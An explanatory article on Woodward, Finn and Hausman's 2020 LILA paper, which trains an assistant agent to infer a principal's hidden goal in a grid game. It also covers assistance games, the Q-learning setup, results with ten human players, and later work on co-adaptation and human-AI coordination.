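# "Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist" (2020): training an agent to infer a person's goal and help with it

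## What problem does the paper address, and how is the task set up?

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020) is a machine-learning paper by Mark Woodward, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. It describes a way to train a software agent, the assistant, to infer another player's goal from how that player moves, and then to help with it. The authors posted a first version in June 2019 and published the paper in April 2020 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence.

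The task is a small grid game in which two players, an assistant and a principal, collect objects of one kind and avoid another. Only the principal knows which kind to collect. During training the principal is a second neural network that stands in for a human, and afterwards a person takes its place. The main finding is that ten people who were new to the research scored higher on average with the trained assistant than alone, 4.2 points a game against 3.8, although nobody had told the assistant the goal. The authors call their training framework LILA, from the initials of the title.

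### Rewards, demonstrations and pointing at a drawer

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train an agent by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards.

Somebody has to write the reward function, and people get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so it does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. For other tasks, a person can do the task well but still cannot write down what makes the result good. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) gives the example of driving,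 where a driver balances several aims at once and would struggle to specify the exact trade-off.

Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward function, but they take work and can fail to show what the agent needs to learn. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in a shorter companion paper, *Training an Interactive Helper*, observe that without interaction a person often cannot tell what the agent is unclear about, or therefore how many demonstrations to give and how complete to make them. People also tend to provide rewards and demonstrations before training starts, when they know least about what the agent will be missing.

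Woodward and colleagues give the example of a robot that unloads a dishwasher. Where the plates go depends on the household, so the robot needs information from its user. If it has already learned most of the job, the user may only need to point at the right drawer, and a full demonstration would mostly repeat what the robot knows. Earlier methods let people give feedback while the agent was learning, but each accepted only one kind, such as a correction, a score, or a choice between two attempts. Woodward and colleagues wanted an agent that could use whatever the person did.

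Pointing only works between parties who already agree on what pointing means. "Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist" proposes giving the assistant this shared understanding by training it together with the principal on many related tasks. Whoever sets up the training still has to write a reward function for those tasks, but the person who later uses the assistant doesn't have to write one.

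### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs another rule to choose among them.

Value learning is the wider project of having an AI system learn what people want from evidence, instead of giving it a hand-written goal. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a paper on the subject by Nate Soares, gives the reason that a machine acts as programmed, and what people program may fit poorly with what they intend. Some versions of the project are more ambitious. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts imitation, which at best matches human performance,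 with learning a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system could serve people better than they serve themselves. Behaviour is limited evidence for anything that broad. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a person who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but may never have had occasion to show it. Woodward and colleagues write about tasks and objectives, and the goals in their experiments are narrower, on the scale of "collect the plums".

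Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in simply applying inverse reinforcement learning to the problem. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a reward for coffee and then pursue coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there, but someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly. The person would do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

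Their remedy was to treat the situation as a game for two players, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Later authors usually call it an assistance game. With a human $H$ and a robot $R$, the game is a tuple

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^{H}, \mathcal{A}^{R}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathcal{A}^{H}$ and $\mathcal{A}^{R}$ are the sets of actions available to each player. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and each value $\theta$ fixes one version of the reward function $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$. $P_0$ is the distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

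The game starts with a state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. Only the human observes $\theta$, but the human and the robot both know $P_0$. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, see the other's action, and receive the same reward.

The human and the robot share a reward, so the human does better when the robot estimates $\theta$ more accurately. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch, without a separate reward for teaching or watching.

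An example from the CIRL paper shows how large the incentive can be. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, a very slight preference for staples. A person who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), and the robot takes the mixed pair as a sign that $\theta$ is in that range. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) treat it as central to the problem that the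 same action both earns reward and conveys information, and that these two purposes can conflict.

A robot can fail to infer a person's goal if it ignores that she is teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two block shapes, where only the person knows which. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while for the second shape a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants the first shape and places her block at the side. If the robot treats her as someone working alone and began with a belief $b$ in the first shape, its belief can rise to at most $2b/(1+b)$. This is less than one half for any $b$ below one third, so the robot completes the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to choose moves that reveal her goal takes the side block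 as a signal and completes the right shape.

### The game that Woodward and colleagues use

The LILA paper does not use the CIRL definition. Its starting point is a more general object, the cooperative partially observable Markov game, with the tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, T, R, \{\Omega^i\}, \{O^i\}, \gamma, H \rangle ,$$

where $i$ numbers the agents. LILA has two, the principal $P$ and the assistant $A$. ($R$ is now only the reward function, and $H$ is a number of steps, not the human.)

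| Symbol | Meaning | In the grid world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | States of the world | Where the agents and the remaining objects are |
| $\mathcal{A}^i$ | Actions of agent $i$ | Left, right, up, down, stay |
| $T$ | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | Agents move; collected objects disappear |
| $R$ | Joint reward for a state and a pair of actions | +1 or −1 per object, plus a movement penalty in some experiments |
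| $\Omega^i$ | Observations that agent $i$ can receive | A grid of bits, or a colour image |
| $O^i$ | Probability of each observation in a given state | Includes the goal for the principal, and normally not for the assistant |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | Weighs later rewards less |
| $H$ | Horizon, the length of an episode | 10 steps |

The agents have no direct access to $T$, $R$ or $O^i$. At time $t$ the environment takes in both actions, samples a new state, and returns a reward $r_t$ together with a new observation for each agent. From any time $t_0$ onwards, the objective is to choose actions that maximise

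$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t_0} + \gamma\, r_{t_0+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t_0+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-t_0}\, r_H\right].$$

Each task is one whole game, and tasks differ in where the objects are and in which class of object to collect, the target class. The principal knows the target class because its observation function $O^P$ includes it, while the assistant's function $O^A$ leaves it out. This difference in observations represents the hidden goal, so the tuple doesn't need the reward parameter $\theta$ that CIRL uses.

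In Experiments 1 to 3, the principal's and assistant's observations differ by two bits per cell. An agent sees each cell as eight bits. Four show whether the cell is visible and whether it holds the principal, the assistant or an object, two give the object's class, and two show whether to collect it. The last two are zero for the assistant, except in half of the tasks in Experiment 3, where it also sees whether to collect each object. In Experiment 4, the agents see 64-by-64-pixel images, and the principal receives the target class as a separate input.

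The reward could also reveal the goal. An assistant that saw the score during play could simply pick up one object and see whether the score rose or fell. Woodward and colleagues therefore withhold rewards until the episode ends, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the principal's behaviour.

The paper mentions its link to CIRL only in a footnote, which describes the tasks as similar to those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, except that the state is only partly visible and neither agent has access to the other's actions. The authors expect this setup to carry over better to learning from people in natural surroundings, which is plausible, but they ran no comparison to test it.

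How much the two differences matter depends on the experiment. In Experiment 1, both agents see the entire grid. The assistant lacks only the target class, and it can usually work out the principal's last move by comparing positions before and after. In Experiments 2 and 3, each agent can see only one cell away, so the assistant can't see the principal move outside that range.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) have since studied games of this general kind in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, and cite Woodward and colleagues as an example of deep networks solving an assistance game. Partial views make these games much harder to solve. In a CIRL game, $\theta$ is the only private information, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search for the best pair of policies to a planning problem for a single agent. That reduction doesn't work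 when each player has its own view of the world, and general exact methods take time that grows doubly exponentially. Woodward and colleagues instead train networks by trial and error, and don't prove how close the result comes to the best pair.

### The rules of the grid world

Experiments 1, 2 and 4 use a five-by-five grid with ten objects. Experiment 3 uses a small L-shaped grid with one object and has only eight possible tasks. The objects come in two classes, shapes in the first three experiments and lemons and plums in the fourth.

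The agents act simultaneously, each picking one of the five actions. An agent collects an object by moving onto its cell, and the object then disappears. Both agents receive the same reward no matter which one collected the object. The reward is +1 for the target class and −1 for the other. Experiments 1B and 3 also subtract a penalty each time the principal moves. Each episode lasts ten time steps and has one new task.

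The agents have no channel for messages. In several earlier projects, agents that trained together did have one, and people found the resulting signals hard to interpret. Woodward and colleagues limited their agents to physical actions, hoping that a person could later join in without learning a code. The agents need to communicate only one bit, lemons or plums, but they have just ten steps, and signalling may take steps they could have used to collect fruit.

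*Training an Interactive Helper* uses a simpler version of the game to show how a helper can infer which of two classes of objects is good from the informed agent's behavior. The two agents share a row of five cells, objects appear at the two ends in turn, and each move by the informed agent reduces the reward by 0.1. If the first object is good, the informed agent collects it. If it is bad, the informed agent stands still, and the helper infers that the other class is good. Either way, the helper then collects the good objects. The informed agent made an average of 3.98 moves per episode with a helper, compared with 29.48 when it trained and played alone, and the average reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of an expected maximum of 10.

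## How are the agents trained, and what do they learn to do together?

The two agents in that one-row game started out untrained. The helper learned to treat a motionless partner as a signal, without being programmed to, because games in which the agents followed this habit scored higher. The grid-world experiments use the same process.

### The training loop

In Experiments 1 to 3, Woodward and colleagues repeat these steps 150,000 times:

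1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the training set. Each task fixes where the objects are and which class is the target.
2. For each task, set the memories of both networks to zero and start a ten-step game.
3. At every step, give each network its own observation. The network outputs a score for each of the five actions. Its agent takes the action with the highest score, except that 5% of the time it picks one at random.
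4. Record both agents' observations and actions, and the joint reward.
5. After the games, measure how far the scores were from the rewards that followed, and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the error.

The random actions let the agents discover the value of moves they currently rate as poor. The two agents take 20 actions in a game, so on average one of those actions is random.

A full training run covers 15 million games. For each experiment, Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents and measured their average score on 100 test tasks. The agents had not seen these tasks in training, except in Experiment 3.

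Each network has two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the grid, and then a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. A final layer turns the contents of the LSTM into the five scores.

### The loss, term by term

The score of an action, written $Q$, is an estimate of all the joint reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. Training such estimates from experience is called Q-learning. The authors' first model uses a separate network for each agent, and they call it MAIDRQN, for multi-agent independent deep recurrent Q-network. Training reduces this loss:

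$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\left[\,y_t - Q_{\theta^i}(o_t^i, a_t^i, h_t^i)\right]^2, \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a}\, Q_{\theta^i}(o_{t+1}^i, a, h_{t+1}^i).$$

The sum runs over all time steps and both agents ($N = 2$). $\theta^i$ is the weights of agent $i$'s network, whereas in the CIRL definition $\theta$ is a hidden goal. The network scores action $a_t^i$ from the current observation $o_t^i$ and the history $h_t^i$, which is what the LSTM has retained from earlier steps. The target $y_t$ is the joint reward $r_t$ the agents received plus the discounted score of the best next action.

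Suppose the assistant picks up a good object, so $r_t = 1$, and its network's value estimate for the best next action is 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value that Woodward and colleagues used in their companion paper, the target $y_t$ is $1 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.9$. If the network's estimate for the pick-up was 2.5, the squared error is 0.16, and the update raises the estimate towards 2.9. The update changes only the estimate, because it treats $y_t$ as fixed. This system computes the target with the current network, whereas many Q-learning systems use an older copy to keep the target steady.

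The loss has no term for communication. The principal learns to be informative only because both agents receive the same reward, $r_t$. If the principal steps towards a lemon and the assistant then collects three lemons, those three points count towards the value of the principal's step. Over many games, moves that tend to precede good work by the assistant get higher scores. The assistant's network likewise learns to give higher scores to actions that fit what the principal has just done.

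The two networks share no weights and are updated separately. This makes the method simple, but each network has to predict rewards earned by the other agent, whose actions it can't access and whose behavior keeps changing. The method worked in Experiments 1 to 3, but the images in Experiment 4 required a different model.

The loss does not guarantee that the two agents will settle on a good pair of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game, in which a human and an assistant learn over many short rounds. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, and the assistant responds to that action. Their analysis finds that coordination is harder when the human changes strategy often, so they have the human change rarely and the assistant adapt quickly. Even with this arrangement, the guarantee approaches only $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward from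 the best joint policy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more across all such games, unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists think are different are in fact the same. LILA has no such division of labour, because it updates both networks after every batch. But a particular game can allow better results than a guarantee that covers every game, and the agents in the grid world came much closer than 63% to the score of a fully informed pair.

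### Inferring the goal within a game

Training changes the weights only between batches of games, so during a game only the LSTM's memory carries information forward in the assistant's network. A game about lemons and a game about plums begin with the same weights and the same empty memory. If the assistant goes for lemons in one and plums in the other, the difference must come from what it has observed since the start. The assistant therefore has to infer the goal from its memory and the current observation.

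Researchers call this arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn. Slow learning across many games produces a network that can learn quickly within one game.

A small calculation illustrates what the assistant has to work out. The numbers are invented. Suppose that lemons and plums are equally likely to be the target, and that the principal steps towards a nearby lemon with probability 0.9 if it wants lemons and 0.2 if it wants plums. The assistant sees the principal take that step. By Bayes' rule, the probability that lemons are the target becomes

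$$P(\text{lemons} \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

Picking up a lemon scores +1 if lemons are the target and −1 if not. Before the step, the expected value of picking one up was $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Afterwards it is $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$. A second step towards a lemon, with the same probabilities, would raise the belief that lemons are the target to about 0.95 and the expected value to about 0.91. Waiting for more evidence makes each pick-up safer but uses up some of the ten steps.

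The network receives only observations and, after the game, an error to reduce. It isn't given this rule or the probabilities in it, but theory gives a reason to expect it to learn something like Bayesian inference. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that training a network with memory on many tasks leads it to keep track of exactly the facts that an ideal Bayesian learner would need. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop of resetting the memory, drawing a task, generating data and updating the weights, and shows that the trained network approximates the Bayesian predictor if it is expressive enough and training fully converges.

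Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the prediction on 14 small tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, and in the other four the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. LSTM networks trained in this way behaved almost identically to the exact solution. The researchers could also approximately translate between the networks' memories and the quantities the Bayesian solution tracks, such as how often each machine had paid out.

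These results make it plausible that LILA's assistant does something similar, but they come from single agents facing tasks with fixed statistics. LILA's assistant gets its evidence from a principal that is also learning, so the equivalents of 0.9 and 0.2 change throughout training and end up specific to one partner. Woodward and colleagues judged their assistants by scores and behaviour, and did not compare them with an exact Bayesian assistant.

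### Experiment 1: how much does the assistant's inference help?

In Experiment 1, both agents see the whole grid. Moving carries no penalty in version 1A, while each move by the principal subtracts 0.4 points in version 1B. Woodward and colleagues compared their full method with three other conditions. In the first, the assistant also observes the target class, which shows how well a pair could do with nothing to infer. In the second, a feed-forward network replaces the assistant's LSTM, so the assistant has no memory. In the third, the principal trains and plays alone.

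| Condition | 1A: joint reward | 1A: from principal / assistant | 1B: joint reward | 1B: from principal / assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant told the goal | 4.9 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 / 4.0 |
| Full method (MAIDRQN) | 4.6 | 3.3 / 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 / 3.2 |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 4.1 / 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 / 1.3 |
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 4.0 / – | 1.2 | 1.2 / – |

In 1A, an assistant that is told the goal gains 0.9 points over having no assistant (4.9 against 4.0). The full method, which has to infer the goal, gains 0.6 points, or about two thirds as much. In 1B, the gains are 2.8 and 2.4 points, so the full method gains about 86% as much. Having to infer the goal lowers the result by a similar amount in both versions (0.3 and 0.4 points). The percentages differ mainly because an assistant can help much more in 1B.

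The movement penalty explains why. A principal gains 0.6 points by walking to a good object one step away and 0.2 for one two steps away, but loses 0.2 at three steps, so on its own it gains only from objects one or two steps away. The assistant moves without penalty, so the pair does best when the principal reveals the goal with as little movement as possible and then stays put. The trained pairs come close to this, with the assistant bringing in 3.2 of the 3.6 points.

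The assistant does worse without memory in both versions. In 1A, the memoryless assistant moves in 80% of steps but never collects anything, and it and the principal together do not score statistically significantly better than the principal alone. This may be because, as the illustration above suggests, an assistant that can't tell which class is good expects to gain nothing from picking up an object. In 1B, the memoryless assistant collects 1.3 points' worth of objects, presumably using clues visible in the current grid, such as where the principal is standing.

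Adding memory is not enough in harder games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a fixed model of a human builder build houses in the video game Minecraft. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas the assistant in Woodward and colleagues' game has to discover only which of two classes is good. With a standard trial-and-error algorithm and an LSTM for memory, the Minecraft assistant built 0.0% of the goal structure on average. Removing the LSTM raised this to 2.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from. Most of the assistant's actions early in training were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their own method, which learns to predict the human's actions and the rewards and uses those predictions to plan, reached 27%.

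### Learning from a principal that stands still

In 1B, the assistant can learn the goal even when the principal does nothing. If the principal starts next to a lemon and lemons are the target, taking it earns 0.6 points after the movement cost, so a well-trained principal would normally take it. If the principal stays still instead, the target is probably plums. Woodward and colleagues show a test game in which the assistant infers the target this way.

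The invented numbers from the earlier illustration show how strong this evidence can be. The principal fails to step towards the lemon with probability 0.1 if it wants lemons and 0.8 if it wants plums. If it doesn't step, the assistant's probability that it wants lemons falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, and the expected value of taking a plum rises to about 0.78. The assistant learns slightly more here from the missing step than it would have from a step. The inference depends on there being only two classes, so that evidence against one is evidence for the other, and on the assistant having learned what this principal does when it wants something.

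The one-row foraging game in the companion paper, *Training an Interactive Helper*, isolates this effect. Based on figures from Woodward and colleagues, the helper added 3.30 points to the average reward, with about 2.55 coming from saved movement and the other 0.75 from better collecting. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the informed agent stop working once it had revealed the goal, which is also the main benefit in 1B.

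### Experiment 2: following the principal to find out

The objects lie around the edge of the grid. An assistant that sees the whole grid can observe the principal from anywhere, but with the one-cell view of Experiment 2, it has to stay near the principal to get evidence of the principal's goal.

The trained assistant moves along with the principal until it sees an action that shows which class is good, then starts collecting. The average joint reward was 4.7, with 2.8 from the principal and 1.9 from the assistant.

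The assistant received no reward for gathering information, so it benefits from following the principal only by scoring more later. The timing is the best evidence that it follows to gather information, since an assistant that had merely learned to stay close would have no reason to leave at that moment. The score of 4.7 is harder to interpret because Woodward and colleagues report no memoryless, solo or fully informed condition for this experiment. It also can't be compared directly with the 4.6 in Experiment 1A, since the objects are in different places.

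### Experiment 3: a question and an answer

In the experiments so far, the principal could assume that the assistant didn't know the goal. In half of Experiment 3's tasks, the assistant can observe for itself whether an object is good, and the principal doesn't know which kind of task it is in. Each of the principal's moves carries a penalty of 0.1, so volunteering the information would lose points unnecessarily half the time.

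With a single object and a one-cell view, the agents developed an exchange that works like a question and answer. When the assistant doesn't know whether the object is good, it moves into the principal's view. The principal then moves until it can see the object. If the object is good, the principal takes one more step towards it, and the assistant collects it. If the object is bad, the principal stops, and the assistant leaves it alone.

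The joint reward was only 0.4, but the maximum possible was also low. If the object is good in half of the tasks, a perfect assistant averages 0.5 points per game, which is what the assistant scored. The principal's reward was −0.1, equal to the penalty for about one move per game.

Woodward and colleagues trained and tested the agents on the same eight tasks, so the result shows that such an exchange can emerge, but not that the agents could use it in a situation they had never met. Also, the assistant's being in the principal's view counts as a "question" early in the game but means nothing later on. In one task, the assistant can already tell that the object is bad and correctly leaves it alone, but later it wanders into the principal's view anyway, and the principal doesn't react. Woodward and colleagues suggest that starting the agents at different random steps might prevent this.

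This difficulty is common when agents communicate through their actions. The survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such communication implicit, as opposed to sending messages over a separate channel. Implicit signals are often ambiguous, because an agent has to tell a deliberate signal from an ordinary move. They also often lead to lower scores than explicit messages. In Experiment 3, the agents avoided the ambiguity by relying on timing, which works only if both have learned the same schedule.

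### What had already emerged in earlier work

Agents had learned to communicate through physical actions before LILA. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had private goals, some of which required another agent to go somewhere. The agents normally coordinated using abstract symbols, but the researchers also tested them without symbols. When agents could see where others were looking, they pointed by looking at a landmark. When they couldn't, the agent that knew the goal walked to the right place to guide its partner there. When the partner could see neither gaze nor movement, the agent that knew the goal pushed it to the spot.

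Pointing and guiding serve much the same purpose as the principal's moves in LILA, so LILA was not the first work in which physical signals emerged. But Mordatch and Abbeel trained their agents quite differently. All of their agents used a single shared policy. They also built a simulation in which they could calculate how a small change in one agent's action would alter everything that followed, including the other agents' behaviour and the final reward. They trained the policy directly on those calculations. In their more complex environments, they added a reward for predicting the other agents' goals.

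Woodward and colleagues' agents have separate networks and learn by trial and error from the joint reward alone, so the method can also work in a world whose dynamics are not differentiable. Mordatch and Abbeel did not test their agents with people, and they left making the agents' communication compatible with human use to future work.

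## Does the assistant understand real people?

In Experiment 4, Woodward and colleagues had people take the principal's role. Players in this version of the game see colour images, which made training so unstable that the researchers switched to a second model.

### Learning from images

In Experiment 4, the networks have to locate the lemons, the plums and the other agent from an image. The image shows about two cells in each direction, so an agent sees the whole grid only from the central cell.

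Most training runs with MAIDRQN, the model from the earlier experiments, became unstable and collapsed before the end. Woodward and colleagues attribute this partly to each network having to predict rewards that the other agent earns. For example, if the principal collects a lemon while the assistant stands still, the assistant's network receives a reward of 1 for standing still, and it can predict that reward only by predicting the principal's move.

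Their second model, MADDRQN (multi-agent dueling deep recurrent Q-network), splits the score of an action into two parts. The value $V$ is the reward still to come if both agents act as well as possible. The advantage $A$ measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the best action has an advantage of zero. For the principal $P$ and the assistant $A$, the model assumes that

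$$Q(o^P, o^A, a^P, a^A) \approx V(o^P, o^A) + A^{P}(o^P, a^P) + A^{A}(o^A, a^A).$$

Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce one squared error. $V$ draws on both agents' memories, so each advantage function doesn't have to account for the other agent's immediate reward and only has to rank its own agent's five actions. $V$ doesn't depend on the agents' actions, so they don't need it to choose one. After training, the assistant acts on its own advantage function and observations, so a person can replace the principal.

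The formula is an approximation because it treats the two agents' actions as having separate effects. For example, when one lemon is left at the last step of a game and both agents can reach it, the pair earns 1 if either agent goes for it and 0 if both stay put. If the assistant stays put, the pair therefore loses nothing when the principal goes, but loses a point when the principal stays. The assistant's advantage function has only one number for staying put, so it can't represent both cases. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false in general but found it useful.

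The improvement was modest. With MADDRQN, 64% of training runs still failed, compared with 75% for MAIDRQN. A run counted as failed if the joint reward fell below 0.1 before training ended. The two networks in this comparison differed only in the split into value and advantages, so the difference in failure rate comes from that split. MADDRQN's failures also came sooner, after 5.6 hours on average against 9.7, so they wasted less computing time.

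The authors don't say how they chose the ten assistants they tested with people, or how many runs they trained in total. They write only that they collected ten training runs per experiment. These ten had almost certainly not collapsed, since the trained pairs averaged 4.6 points with a standard deviation of only 0.2. If 36% of runs succeed, getting ten successes takes about 28 runs on average. Setting aside collapsed runs is reasonable, because a developer can spot a collapse without involving any people. But the results with people then describe the method when training works, which is a minority of the time.

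### Ten people and ten assistants

Each of the ten participants played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone, in random order, after ten practice games of each kind. A separate window showed which fruit to collect.

The written instructions explained the scoring and told participants that the assistant was a neural network that didn't know which fruit was right and had to learn this from them. Participants therefore had a reason to make their first moves informative, and the practice games let them find out what the assistant responded to. The study shows that people can work with the assistant once they know this much about it, but not how well the assistant would infer the goal of someone who was doing the task without trying to teach it.

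| Players | Joint reward | From principal or person | From assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People scored 0.4 points more with the assistant than alone. Woodward and colleagues tested the change in each participant's score, which is fair for a small group whose members differ in skill, and found it significant at the 99% level. A trained principal gained 0.7 points from the assistant, so people got a little over half of that benefit. The shortfall came entirely from the assistant's contribution, which was 1.3 points with a person and 2.0 with the principal it had trained with.

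### When the assistant collects the wrong fruit

In 12% of the 200 games with a person, the assistant always collected the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, the average joint reward was 4.7.

Woodward and colleagues do not report the average for the wrong-fruit games, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Call that average $x$. Then

$$0.88 \times 4.7 + 0.12\,x = 4.2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \approx 0.5.$$

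The published averages are given to one decimal place, so the true figure could be between about −0.3 and 1.3. Even the top of that range is far below the 3.8 points that people scored alone. The same arithmetic for each player's share gives about +3.6 for the person and −3.1 for the assistant. So in these games, people collected almost as many points as they would have alone, and the assistant lost most of them.

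The average gain of 0.4 points includes games in which the assistant did real harm. If the wrong-fruit games were otherwise typical, people scored about 0.9 points more than they did alone when the assistant inferred their goal correctly, and about 3.3 points less when it was wrong. These losses cancelled roughly half of the total benefit. On the same estimates, people would do better alone if the assistant was wrong in more than about one game in five.

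The 4.7 figure also makes pairs of a person and an assistant look slightly better than the trained pairs, whose figure is 4.6. The comparison favors the pairs with people because it excludes the assistant's failures with them but includes any failures with the trained principal.

The results also don't show why the assistant went wrong. Each participant seems to have played with only one assistant, so when a pair did badly, the cause could be an unusual player, a poorly trained assistant, or a mismatch between their habits.

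### Habits that suit only one partner

Woodward and colleagues describe one way an assistant's habits can fail to suit a new partner. In Experiment 2, the two agents tended to always move in the same direction on the first step, whatever the task, and that direction differed from one training run to the next. The researchers call such agents overly co-adapted, meaning that their habits work with each other but not necessarily with anyone else. Each agent could see only one cell away, so an assistant that always starts by going left would immediately lose sight of a person who goes right.

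Joint training does not remove a habit like this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents that train together reach a point where neither can score more by changing its behaviour alone. Going left first and going right first may be equally good, but once both agents go left, an agent that tries going right loses points. The agents then stop getting any experience of going right during training.

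To address this, Woodward and colleagues propose training the assistant with a population of partners instead of one, which they left to future work.

Zachary Robertson summarized the paper in 2019 for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He found the results interesting but thought the 64% failure rate cast doubt on how well the method would work in less trivial environments. The failures may have more to do with the learning algorithm than with the idea of joint training. The algorithm lacked the older copy of the network that is usually kept to hold its targets steady.

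Rohin Shah, then at UC Berkeley, thought transfer to people worked in this game because the principal has only a few reasonable strategies, so an artificial principal and a person will behave much alike. In a more complex environment with many ways to interact, he wrote, "we can't expect such generalization." This problem would remain even if training always succeeded. He said he had a paper on the subject coming out soon.

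### Testing the prediction in a kitchen

That paper was Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. It introduced a test environment based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup.

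The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves, which is called self-play, and others with a model of a human player built by imitating recorded games between people. The self-play agents did very well with each other but far worse with a second human model that they had not trained with. In one kitchen, where the players walk in a ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go the same way, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with a partner who went the other way. This is the same problem as the first-move habit in Experiment 2, but it does more harm here.

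Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people. The agents trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents, though they were clearly ahead in only three of the five kitchens. The gap was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers guess that this was because people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them. The participants in Experiment 4 could have adapted in the same way during their ten practice games.

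These results support Shah's prediction, but Carroll and colleagues compared different kinds of agent only with each other and with pairs of people, not with a person working alone. Their results show that joint training transfers poorly compared with what is possible, but they don't show that people would do better without the agent.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tried a version of the population remedy in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 Overcooked agents independently by self-play, so that each could develop its own habits. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, then trained a new agent with all of these copies as partners. The copies no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them, whereas in LILA the principal and the assistant keep adapting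 to each other.

In a study with 114 participants, this method, called fictitious co-play, scored higher than both self-play and an agent trained with a human model, and participants preferred it to both. Much of the benefit came from the less skilled partners. When the researchers kept only the fully trained copies, the number of soups delivered with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Training LILA's assistant with expert partners who have different habits would therefore probably solve only part of the problem. People also hesitate and make mistakes, and an assistant that has trained only with competent principals may interpret a mistake as a deliberate signal.

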